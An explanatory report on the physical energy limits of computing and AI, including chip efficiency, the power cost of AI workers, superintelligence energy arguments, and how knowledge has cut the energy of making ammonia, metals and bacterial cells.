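Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, drew 21 megawatts and performed 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that matches the computation of 1,700 brains and uses about 12 kilowatts for each, some 600 times the brain's 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* gives a much larger ratio, over a million, because it compares the power of the largest supercomputer with that of a single brain, although the supercomputer might do the work of many.

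The brain also operates far above the Landauer limit. Its 20 watts, divided among 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, come to between 7 million and 700 million times the limit per signal.

### Where the energy goes

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far ordinary chips can improve. Their reference point is NVIDIA's H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2023, which uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. By their figures, the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it completes in a clock cycle. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so an operation involves roughly 15,000 switchings. Each switching, including charging the wire, therefore uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 16,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

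So the chip switches many transistors and uses a lot of energy to switch each one. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800 transistors. The chip's other transistors store data, route it or handle different number formats, and removing them makes the chip more efficient but able to do fewer things.

Part of the energy used in each switching operation is a safety margin against errors. If the barrier that holds a bit in place is only *kT* ln 2 high, heat can easily flip the bit. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances for an error each second. Keeping errors below one a day requires a barrier of about 58 *kT*, or some 80 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues allow a factor of ten to a hundred. Cutting the error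 rate by another factor of 10,000 takes only 9 *kT* more.

That leaves a factor of about 200 per switching, and most of it goes into wires. A chip sends a signal by charging or discharging a wire, which loses ½*CV*², where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* the voltage. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007, so sending a signal farther still takes more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), and fetching one from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the 0.15 that Ho and colleagues list for the arithmetic done on it. A chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

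Lowering the voltage would reduce the loss, which grows with the square of *V*. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and in theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036. But at such low voltages, a transistor that is "on" carries only about four times as much current as one that is "off". It also switches slowly, and current leaks through the whole circuit while it does. In studies of real circuits, energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the loss by a factor of 12 but make the chip slower.

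Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and sampled from the ranges many times. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the length of the numbers. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way. NVIDIA's Rubin data centre manages 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 340 times less than the central estimate. Part of that gap comes from outside the chips. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling.

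### Computing without erasing

The ceiling also assumes that a chip throws away the energy stored in a wire whenever it switches. *Reversible computing* is an attempt to recover that energy. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the inputs can't always be worked out from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. A reversible machine can compute an answer, copy it into blank memory, and then run the calculation in reverse to clear its scratch work without erasing anything. The answer must eventually be erased, but the billions of intermediate bits don't have to be. Carlsmith notes that in theory even very complicated calculations need few erasures, with a manageable increase in steps and memory.

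The hardware would also have to charge its wires gradually. Raising the voltage over a time *τ*, through a resistance *R*, loses about *CV*² × *RC*/*τ* of energy. Going slower wastes less, as with the glass bead in Lyon. A reversible chip that takes ten times as long loses a tenth as much energy per operation, but it needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Signals would also have to arrive in step, which Ho and colleagues think would require a substantial redesign. Their estimate excludes reversible chips.

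Blank memory acts as a fuel in AI computing, as it did for Szilard's demon. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) warn that leaving out the energy used to prepare this memory can make a machine seem to learn using almost no energy.

### The power bill of one AI worker

Suppose an eight-chip server draws 12 kilowatts and delivers 30 petaFLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate is that matching the human brain takes about 1 petaFLOP/s, so with the right software the server could run 30 workers, each as capable as a person. Each worker would draw 400 watts, or about 13 gigajoules over a year of continuous work. That is close to the energy needed to produce 170 kilograms of aluminium.

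Newer hardware reduces the bill. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, also an eight-chip server, delivers 140 petaFLOP/s for about 24 kilowatts, or roughly 170 watts per worker. But the uncertainty about the brain is far larger than the difference between two generations of chips:

| FLOP/s per worker | Power, 12 kW server | Power, Rubin server | Aluminium with the same energy as a year on the 12 kW server |
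|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 W | 1.7 W | 1.7 kg |
| 10¹⁵ | 400 W | 170 W | 170 kg |
| 10¹⁷ | 40 kW | 17 kW | 17 tonnes |
| 10²¹ | 400 MW | 170 MW | 170,000 tonnes |

In heavy industry, thinking usually uses less energy than production. At the central estimate, if a worker running on the older server oversees the production of more than half a kilogram of new aluminium a day, it uses less energy than making the metal does. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the threshold is about 46 kilograms a day, which a worker in a large factory could still easily exceed.

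Designing a machine can take more energy than producing its materials. If a thousand AI engineers spend a year designing a machine that contains one tonne of aluminium, they use about 170 times as much energy as it takes to produce the metal for the first copy. The two are equal after about 170 copies, and after a million the design work is only about 0.02% of the total. If each AI engineer needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it takes about 17,000 copies for the two to be equal. So thinking uses more energy than materials when a lot of it goes into something small that is built only once, or if matching a human brain takes far more computing than Carlsmith expects.

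All of these figures assume chips running at peak speed, so they understate the energy used in practice. Ostrovsky puts a free chatbot's reply at about 100 trillion operations and 0.6 watt-hours, or roughly 2,200 joules, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At the Rubin data centre's peak efficiency, 100 trillion operations would take 14 joules. Older chips, idle time, memory traffic and the development share could all contribute to that 150-fold difference, but the published figures don't break it down by cause. If AI workers had the same overhead, each would draw tens of kilowatts even in the central case.

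### What AI uses now

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in AI-focused ones. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world total.

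Ostrovsky estimates AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. In the United States, AI uses a few percent of electricity, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%). If the trend continues, American AI data centres could draw 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

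AI's energy use is growing even though the IEA finds that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. People are also giving AI bigger jobs, and generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

In the short run, construction limits AI more than thermodynamics does. Developers are waiting for grid connections and gas turbines, and the IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

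### How much room is left

Forethought's research note, which its authors call rough, estimates how far AI could improve before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were more hardware.

Chips could become about two orders of magnitude more energy-efficient before reaching Ho and colleagues' ceiling, or about six if engineers find another technology that approaches the Landauer limit. The six-order estimate comes from dividing 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, assuming ten erasures per operation, by today's roughly 10¹³. Reversible computing could increase efficiency further.

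Forethought estimates that the energy available to AI on Earth could grow by five orders of magnitude. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and it supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power could then multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000, though how fast the panels could be built is a separate problem. Some of the hundredfold rise has already happened. At 30 gigawatts, AI would use about 0.9% of the world's electricity, which leaves a factor of 10 to 30 before it reaches Forethought's maximum share. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more orders of magnitude.

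Software gets the largest allowance, about twelve orders of magnitude, and has the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning. The note assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one in a brain. The gap between the two is five orders of magnitude. The note then adds four to ten more because human learning is wasteful, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and their brains evolved by blind search. The total is nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

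The starting figure now looks too high. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ operations, a thousandth of that figure. If models trained with that many operations are about as capable as Forethought supposed GPT-6 would be, the same reasoning leaves about nine orders of magnitude. The four to ten orders of magnitude attributed to improving on human learning are an untested judgement.

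Still, even nine is more than either the chips or the Earth's energy supply offers alone, and software improvements need no new power stations. If intelligence can replace energy anywhere in AI, it is in software, and the tenfold yearly fall in energy per task is evidence that some of this replacement is already happening.

### Would a superintelligence need more power than the world has?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that energy makes superintelligence very unlikely on present kinds of hardware. They multiply four numbers:

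*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the power of a human brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and *f* is how much less efficient computers are than the brain. *G* is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and *s* is the factor by which it has to outdo them. The paper sets *G* at eight billion, because humanity achieves things collectively, and *s* at three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

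The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. They scale this up to a human brain running in real time and conclude that computers are 2.7 × 10¹³ times less efficient than the brain. (Their inputs give about a quarter of that, which makes little difference here.) The resulting estimate is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2% of the Sun's output. Outdoing one person would take about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

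With the Rubin server and Carlsmith's central estimate, *f* is about 14. A machine equal to three brains then needs around 500 watts. Even at 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, the machine needs about 500 megawatts. Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1,700-megawatt data centre by early 2028.

The choice of *G* is easier to defend. Doing three times the work of eight billion people would take about 4 terawatts even at the central estimate, more than the world's average electrical power of 3.3 terawatts. But a machine can be superintelligent without replacing everyone at once. A million of the AI workers described above would draw 170 megawatts.

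The main disagreement is about what a machine has to copy. The Blue Brain figures imply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s for one human brain in real time, 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't reproduce the brain's biology, but argue that it must do the same amount of computation and that clever programming can't reduce it. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model can leave out most of the chemistry. The evidence since 2023 favours Carlsmith, as coding agents now do skilled work on ordinary chips without simulating any cell chemistry. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate is so high because they assumed such shortcuts can't work.

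### Is superintelligence like perpetual motion?

Neil Lawrence makes a more fundamental objection in a 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagines carmakers in 1925 spending heavily on a race to build a car that needs no fuel, and calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly". In a footnote, he limits this criticism to a "superintelligence singularity", which usually means runaway self-improvement.

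Lawrence's *The Inaccessible Game* (2025) sets out the theory behind the post. It describes an abstract system, closed to outside observers, in which the parts' separate entropies always add up to the same total and the whole evolves by producing entropy as fast as that constraint allows. Lawrence derives from it a principle equivalent to Landauer's. He also says that he has probably made some mathematical errors and that the work is far from finished. So far, a designer could not use it to work out how capable a machine can be.

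The second law limits an irreversible computer with power *P* to erasing *P*/(*kT* ln 2) bits per second, so self-improvement can't make it infinitely fast. A learner also can't store more information about the world than its data contain. This limit from information theory, which Takahashi and Hayashi use in their proofs, may matter more in practice. However fast a sealed-off AI thinks, it can't find out the strength of an alloy that nobody has measured, unless the answer follows from what it already knows.

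But none of this limits AI to the human level. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers without reversible computing. That is a million times his central estimate for the brain. An AI that designs better chips is more like an engineer improving an engine that wastes nearly all its fuel than a car without fuel, because its data centre is connected to a power station. Lawrence is right that the improvement must end somewhere, and Forethought makes the same point about models in which progress goes to infinity. But today's chips use five million times the minimum energy, so the end could be a long way off.

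### Measuring intelligence per joule

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Several recent papers try to connect it to the energy needed to solve a problem, which engineers would like to know.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a machine on a set of tasks, weights each task by difficulty, and divides the machine's power by the total. He then assumes that the score can't exceed some constant *α* times the number of irreversible bit operations. This gives a minimum:

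power / intelligence ≥ *F* × *kT* ln 2 / (*α* × *τ*)

*F* is the hardware's overhead and *τ* is the time taken. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning merges alternative histories and overwrites memories, which a machine can't undo. But nobody has measured *α*, and if complicated calculations need very few erasures, *α* may have no fixed value. Software also accounts for a good deal of the rapid fall in energy per task, so in practice *α* would keep changing.

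Takahashi and Hayashi measure an agent's learning and control separately, both per joule of energy. Learning is the number of new bits the agent stores about the structure of a chosen environment. Control is how much information the agent's actions can carry through to its own later sensor readings. At room temperature, a machine that reuses its memory can learn at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They warn that the numbers depend on the benchmark, so machines can be meaningfully compared only if they are tested on the same environment with the same energy accounting.

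*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) measures an agent's effects on the outside world. It takes the goal-directed work the agent causes, beyond what would have happened if it had stayed passive, and divides it by the information the agent has irreversibly processed. A single bit that starts a large automated process therefore gets credit for what follows. This measure comes closest to the kind of steering an engineer does, but it also depends on luck, since an operator who opens the gate of a full reservoir scores higher than one who makes the same decision at a half-empty one.

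Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that none of these counts useful knowledge itself. His measure is the gain in information that helps an agent predict or control whatever matters to its goal, divided by the work the agent dissipates. In his toy example, agents see two bits, one that shows the right action and one that is noise. An agent that stores only the useful bit dissipates 16 *kT* ln 2 over eight rounds. One that memorises both dissipates 24 *kT* ln 2 and does equally well in training, but it succeeds in only 54% of new settings with varying amounts of noise, while the first agent succeeds in 100%. An agent that stores only the noise also dissipates 16 *kT* ln 2 and gains no useful information. A trained model that has stopped learning scores zero however much work it does, so Djordjevic reports how widely an agent succeeds as a separate number.

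None of these measures can yet predict the energy needed to find, say, a better catalyst. That would require knowing how many calculations and experiments the search will take, which depends on the problem and the search method. A chemist with a good theory might need to test a dozen candidates, while a blind search might need to test a billion.

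## Ammonia and metals: how far knowledge has cut the energy of making materials

Crops need nitrogen, which makes up about four-fifths of the air, but they can't use it in that form because its atoms are tightly bonded in pairs. Something has to split the pairs and attach the atoms to other elements before a plant can take them up. Chemists call this *fixing* nitrogen, and factories have done it since about 1905. The best factories now use about a sixth of the energy that the first ones did to fix the same amount.

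### From the electric arc to natural gas

The Birkeland–Eyde process, which began in Norway, blew air through an electric arc so hot that nitrogen and oxygen combined. Water then turned the resulting gases into nitric acid. In *1921–2021*, a history of ammonia made with hydropower, Rouwenhorst, Travis and Lefferts (2022) put the energy use at 3.1 megajoules per mole of nitrogen, or 182 gigajoules for the roughly 58,700 moles in a tonne of ammonia. The rival cyanamide process, which reacted nitrogen with calcium carbide, used only 41 gigajoules for the same amount of nitrogen.

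In 1909 Fritz Haber and Robert Le Rossignol showed that nitrogen and hydrogen can combine directly at high pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch scaled this up at the German chemical company BASF, which opened the first plant in 1913 and used coal to make the hydrogen. Coal-based plants used 95 to 100 gigajoules per tonne in the 1920s. BCInsight (2023), a trade publisher, puts the earliest ones above 200. By either figure, Haber–Bosch started out using more energy than the cyanamide process. Plants that made hydrogen by splitting water with hydroelectricity used 48 to 50 gigajoules per tonne, also slightly more than cyanamide, but they replaced the cyanamide process because they needed less capital. Most ammonia was still made with coal, which was cheap.

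Smith, Hill and Torrente-Murciano (2019), in *Current and future role of Haber–Bosch ammonia in a carbon-free energy landscape*, supply the later figures:

| Process | Energy used (GJ per tonne of ammonia or equivalent) | Minimum for that route (GJ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric arc, to nitric acid | 182 | under 1 |
| Ammonia with hydropower, 1920s | 48–50 | 21.3 |
| Ammonia from coal, 1920s | 95–100 | about 20 |
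| Typical ammonia plant, mid-1950s | over 60 | about 20 |
| Best plants on natural gas today | 27.4–31.8 | 22.2 |

The energy needed to make ammonia goes into getting the hydrogen, because nitrogen and hydrogen give off 2.7 gigajoules of heat per tonne of ammonia when they combine. Making ammonia from water and nitrogen raises the free energy by 19.9 gigajoules per tonne, which is the thermodynamic minimum. The minimum for making it from methane, the main component of natural gas, is 22.2 gigajoules per tonne, with 17.7 going in as raw material and 4.5 burned to heat the reactor that strips out the hydrogen. Published minimums, such as 20.9 from Cardiff University (2024) and 19 from BCInsight, vary with what they include.

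The biggest energy saving in ammonia production came from replacing coal with methane. Large centrifugal compressors, better reuse of heat and better catalysts for the hydrogen step brought further savings. Progress slowed sharply after 1990, and a good plant from 1995 would still meet today's best-practice standard. In that plant, about 60% of the losses, or 6.6 gigajoules per tonne, occurred in the steam turbines that drive the compressors. The turbines run on leftover heat, and even an ideal steam system of this kind turns less than half of that heat into work.

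### What a catalyst changes

Nitrogen and hydrogen don't turn into ammonia when mixed at room temperature, even though ammonia has less free energy. The two atoms in each nitrogen molecule have to separate first, which takes a lot of energy, called the *activation energy* *E*\*. Molecules occasionally get enough from random thermal motion, and the fraction of encounters that succeed is roughly e^(−*E*\*/*kT*). Without a catalyst, the gases need a temperature of several thousand kelvin to react at a useful rate.

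A *catalyst* gives a reaction another path with lower energy barriers and comes out unchanged. At 700 kelvin, lowering a barrier by 100 kilojoules per mole makes the reaction about 30 million times faster. *Reactions at Surfaces*, Ertl's Nobel lecture (2007), traces the path to ammonia on iron. Nitrogen molecules stick to the metal, and their atoms separate as they bond with the iron. Each nitrogen atom then picks up three hydrogen atoms, one at a time, and leaves as ammonia, which frees the surface for more nitrogen.

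The thermodynamic minimum stays the same, because it depends only on the starting materials and the product. A catalyst speeds up the forward and reverse reactions by the same factor, so it can't change the final balance between ammonia and the gases it is made from. If it could, someone could put the catalyst into a sealed cylinder, let the shift in the balance push a piston, then take the catalyst out and let the mixture return to its old balance. Repeating this would produce unlimited work from heat at a single temperature, which the second law rules out.

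A good catalyst can still save energy indirectly. More of the gas becomes ammonia at low temperature. High pressure also increases the yield, because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. A poor catalyst needs a higher temperature to work at a useful speed, so the operator has to raise the pressure to compensate, and compressing gas takes energy. Even modern plants, at 400 to 450°C and 150 to 250 times atmospheric pressure, convert only about 15% of the gas on each pass, so they condense the ammonia and recycle the rest.

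But a better catalyst could save little more energy. Smith and colleagues estimate that an all-electric plant with today's equipment would use 38.2 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia: 35.5 to split water and 2.7 to separate nitrogen from air and run the compressors. A perfect ammonia catalyst could therefore save at most 7% of the total. It could save more in a gas-fed plant, where the ammonia stage and its turbines lose 6.4 gigajoules per tonne, but more efficient motors could recover much of that without any new chemistry.

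### Twenty thousand tests

Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world had only about 80 kilograms of it. Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it. BASF gave the search for something cheaper to Alwin Mittasch. According to the biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the catalyst metal briefly forms a nitride (a compound with nitrogen) and remembered that certain stable oxides help nitrides to form. Haber had tried pure iron hundreds of times without success, but an impure iron from a Swedish ore worked. The search ended with iron containing small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides.

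Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalled that 24 small reactors ran day and night for years and that the number of tests eventually reached 20,000. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, says the only way to find a catalyst was to make and test each material, at a pace of 50 to 100 a week. At that pace, 20,000 tests take four to eight years. But Bosch quotes a patent from April 1910 that already describes mixed catalysts, so the idea that worked seems to have come early, and much of the testing must have gone into improving these catalysts and learning what poisoned them.

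BASF had found a catalyst, but its first two large reactor tubes burst after 80 hours because hot hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. Bosch tried other metals and insulation before he designed a tube with a thin inner lining of soft steel and holes drilled through the strong outer wall, which let the hydrogen escape harmlessly. One of BASF's early reactors made more than 800,000 tonnes of ammonia over 55 years, according to BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air*.

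A full explanation of the catalyst took much longer. In 1974, a pioneer of the field said that nobody had settled whether nitrogen reacts on the iron as single atoms or as molecules. Ertl and others later worked out the individual steps, and a calculation based on them closely matched the output of real plants. This understanding hardly changed the recipe. Rouwenhorst (2026), in *Novel Ammonia Production Technologies*, finds that the iron catalysts in today's plants are more active than Mittasch's but very similar in composition. From the 1990s, the engineering firm Kellogg added a ruthenium catalyst that let plants run at 90 times atmospheric pressure. Ruthenium then became so expensive that some plants went back to iron.

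### AI catalyst searches

AI has made it far easier to generate candidate catalysts. In June 2026, Li, Qi and colleagues, in *Reaction-Network-Level Discovery of Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts via Ten-Million-Scale Generative Exploration*, used a generative model to propose about 15 million surface structures for each of four intermediates, the forms that nitrogen takes on its way to ammonia. At 100 tests a week, Mittasch's laboratory would have needed more than 11,000 years to test all 60 million. The team removed duplicates, estimated how strongly a selection of the surfaces would hold each intermediate, and looked for materials with suitable estimates for all four. They found 279, while smaller searches had found few or none. The 279 included combinations based on iron and ruthenium, which chemists already knew to work. In more detailed calculations, iron with vanadium looked promising for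 splitting nitrogen.

Each of the 279 is only a set of elements, though, without a recipe. The paper grouped structures by the elements they contained, regardless of proportions, and used a deliberately loose cutoff that doesn't measure catalytic activity. Mittasch's success depended on small additions and on the texture of the iron, which a list of elements leaves out.

In a different kind of process, a nitride of cobalt and molybdenum can give up half its nitrogen to hydrogen, making ammonia, and then take up more from nitrogen gas. In *Prediction and Screening of η-carbide-type Nitrides for Ammonia Synthesis*, Mikek, Humphrey and colleagues (2026) calculated the energy of this change for many related compounds and picked out several, including two nitrides that contain tungsten. Laboratories have yet to test these in a full cycle. In an earlier experiment, the related iron–molybdenum nitride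 did not form the nitrogen-poor material that the cycle needs.

Software can also take over more of the researcher's job. *Catalyst-Agent* (2026) describes a language model that chooses materials, runs the calculations and modifies candidates that fall short. When it succeeded, it took an average of 1 to 3.5 attempts. The system in *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) also predicts reaction rates. In seven tests, its predictions were within a factor of two of the experimental values, which spanned a factor of 10,000. The new catalysts it proposed for turning propane into propylene have been simulated but not made.

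None of these searches has yet led to a new catalyst being used in an ammonia plant. Engineers still have to make the material, shape it into pellets and check that it survives years of heat and impurities. AZoM's *Combining AI and Automation to Revolutionize Industrial Catalyst Engineering* puts the usual time from discovery to commercial use at 15 to 20 years. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States is combining AI with robotic laboratories and pilot plants to cut this to less than five years, starting with catalysts that turn waste into chemicals. If this works, it will mainly save time and reduce the number of failed attempts.

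### Comparing 123 materials

Damon Binder's 2026 study of a solar industry run by robots includes a comparison of 123 materials. For each one, he set the *embodied energy*, the energy spent to make it from raw resources, against the thermodynamic minimum for making it from what occurs naturally in the ground and air. Most of the minimums lie between a few megajoules per kilogram and a few tens. Here are some of the values he uses:

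| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 | 2.6 |
| Silicon for power switches | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below 0 | – |

The world's best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy. Both metals occur as oxides, and most of that minimum goes into removing the oxygen, which no design can avoid. Producers have also had strong reasons to save energy for over a century because they buy so much of it. In a blast furnace, hot gas rises through the descending ore and warms it, so relatively little heat escapes at the top. An aluminium smelter applies electricity directly to dissolved oxide. Much of its loss is heat from the electrical resistance of the molten bath, but this heat also keeps the bath molten. Binder notes that the ratios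 for both metals have barely changed despite decades of effort.

The minimum energy for making copper is below zero because its usual ore contains sulfur, and burning that sulfur all the way to sulfuric acid releases more free energy than freeing the copper requires. But a tonne of copper takes roughly 200 tonnes of rock, and crushing that rock uses far more energy than the chemistry. Even if the copper atoms were scattered singly through the rock, an ideal sorter could collect them for about 0.3 megajoules per kilogram of copper, less than a hundredth of what producers use. Knowledge could still save a lot of energy by reducing the amount of rock crushed, either by finding richer deposits or by using sensors to reject barren lumps before they reach the mill.

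A better process could save at most the gap between the minimum energy and what production uses now, but such a process may be hard to find. Freeing titanium from its oxide takes at least 19 megajoules per kilogram, less than the minimum for aluminium, but actual production uses far more. Hot titanium absorbs oxygen, which makes it brittle, so producers first turn the oxide into a chloride and then remove the chlorine with magnesium, in sealed batches. Recovering the magnesium then takes more electricity. Binder writes that every attempt to replace this process has failed.

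### Counting fuel or electricity

Databases of embodied energy usually count the fuel burned at the power station, not the electricity that reaches the factory. Suppose an aluminium smelter uses 58 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, exactly twice the minimum. If the electricity comes from a coal plant with an efficiency of 40%, the database will show 145 megajoules, or five times the minimum. A better smelter could save at most half of the energy, although the database figure suggests 80%. The rest of the loss is at the power station and would not be counted if the smelter switched to solar power. Binder's comparison of the 123 materials follows the fuel convention, so it overstates how much energy industry wastes.

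The same problem affects the history of ammonia. The hydropower plants of the 1920s seem twice as efficient as the coal plants, at 48 to 50 gigajoules against 95 to 100, but the first figure is for electricity and the second is for coal. Generating 49 gigajoules of electricity from coal, even at a modern efficiency of 40%, would have taken about 120 gigajoules of fuel. Today the comparison is misleading in the opposite way, because an electric plant that uses 38.2 gigajoules looks worse than a gas plant that uses 30, even though it burns no fuel when it runs on wind or solar power.

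### Why the last savings take more equipment

A heat exchanger shows why it gets harder to approach the minimum. It passes heat through a metal wall from a hot stream to a cooler one, at a rate proportional to the wall's area times the temperature difference across it. Heat loses some of its ability to do work as it crosses that difference. To reduce the loss without slowing production, an engineer has to make the temperature difference smaller and the wall larger.

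When one gigajoule of heat passes through a wall into a stream at 700 kelvin, in surroundings at 300 kelvin, a temperature difference of 50 kelvin across the wall destroys about 29 megajoules of potential work. Doubling the wall area halves the difference to 25 kelvin and cuts the loss to 15 megajoules. Doubling it again cuts the loss to 7.5 megajoules. The second doubling saves half as much as the first and takes twice as much extra metal, so each added square metre saves only about a quarter as much. Removing the loss completely would take an infinitely large wall or an infinitely slow plant. The same kind of limit applies to erasing a bit slowly with a glass bead.

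The larger equipment also takes energy to build. Binder designed a light aluminium smelting cell that would last one year. Building it takes 2.6 million megajoules, or 3.2 megajoules for each kilogram of the 810 tonnes of metal it makes. Running twice as many cells at half the current would reduce resistance losses, but it would save energy overall only if it cut those losses by more than 3.2 megajoules per kilogram. Adding cells is more worthwhile if they last longer, but even then the most economical plant uses much more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

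### What better knowledge could still save

If the product and route stay the same, perfect knowledge could save 19 to 30% of the energy in the best gas-fed ammonia plants and about half in the best iron and aluminium works. Real plants will save less, for the reasons just given. Older plants could save more, but mostly by installing equipment that engineers already know how to build. Only materials like copper, silicon and titanium leave room for a large improvement in the process itself.

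Using less of a material has no such limit. About three-quarters of the world's ammonia goes into fertiliser, and Johnson describes farmland so full of nitrates that they wash into rivers and coastal waters. A farmer who gets the same harvest with 30% less fertiliser saves as much energy as a perfect ammonia plant would, whether the ammonia comes from an old plant or a new one. Makers of metal and plastic goods can also use less material by making parts thinner. Binder's minimal solar panel, a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, gets most of its advantage this way.

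Plants can take up nitrogen as nitrate as well as ammonia. By standard chemical tables, the minimum energy for turning air and water into dilute nitric acid is less than one gigajoule for the nitrogen in a tonne of ammonia. That is under a twentieth of the minimum for ammonia, because it doesn't require making hydrogen. Yet the electric arc process, which made dilute nitric acid, used about 250 times this minimum and was the most wasteful of the early methods. The Australian start-up PlasmaLeap has returned to the idea, making nitrogen oxides in a plasma and then converting them to ammonia. Rouwenhorst reports that its process used 151 gigajoules per tonne (42 kilowatt-hours per kilogram) in 2023 and that the company hopes to reach 72 gigajoules per tonne. Even that target is more than twice what a good gas-fed plant uses, though the plasma runs on electricity and the gas plant burns fuel.

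## Bacteria and molecular factories: the cost of building fast and accurately

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two micrometres long, makes thousands of kinds of molecules at 37°C, whereas an ammonia plant needs temperatures above 400°C and very high pressure to make a molecule of four atoms. In rich broth, one cell can divide in two in 20 minutes. The bacterium is the best evidence that very small machines can build precise things quickly, so its energy use is a good starting point for judging proposals to build artificial ones.

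### The energy budget of one division

A new *E. coli* cell has a dry mass of about 0.3 picograms (3 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms). Most of it is protein, whose amino acids are linked by about 1.6 billion peptide bonds. A cell dividing in broth releases about 220 *kT* of heat for each of those bonds, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules in total.

Cells power most of their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases about 20 *kT* in a living cell when it loses a phosphate group. Biologists disagree about how much ATP a cell needs to divide. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* estimates 5.7 billion molecules, not counting upkeep, and argues that this figure fits the measured growth of bacterial cultures. Other estimates range from 20 to 50 billion. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* puts upkeep at about 12% of the total, which brings the lower estimate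 to about 6.5 billion.

| What is counted | Joules per cell | Megajoules per kg of dry cell |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy to assemble the cell's large molecules | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.33 |
| ATP used, on the lower count | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 |
| Heat released in rich broth | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 |
| All the sugar consumed when a cell grows on glucose | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 48 |

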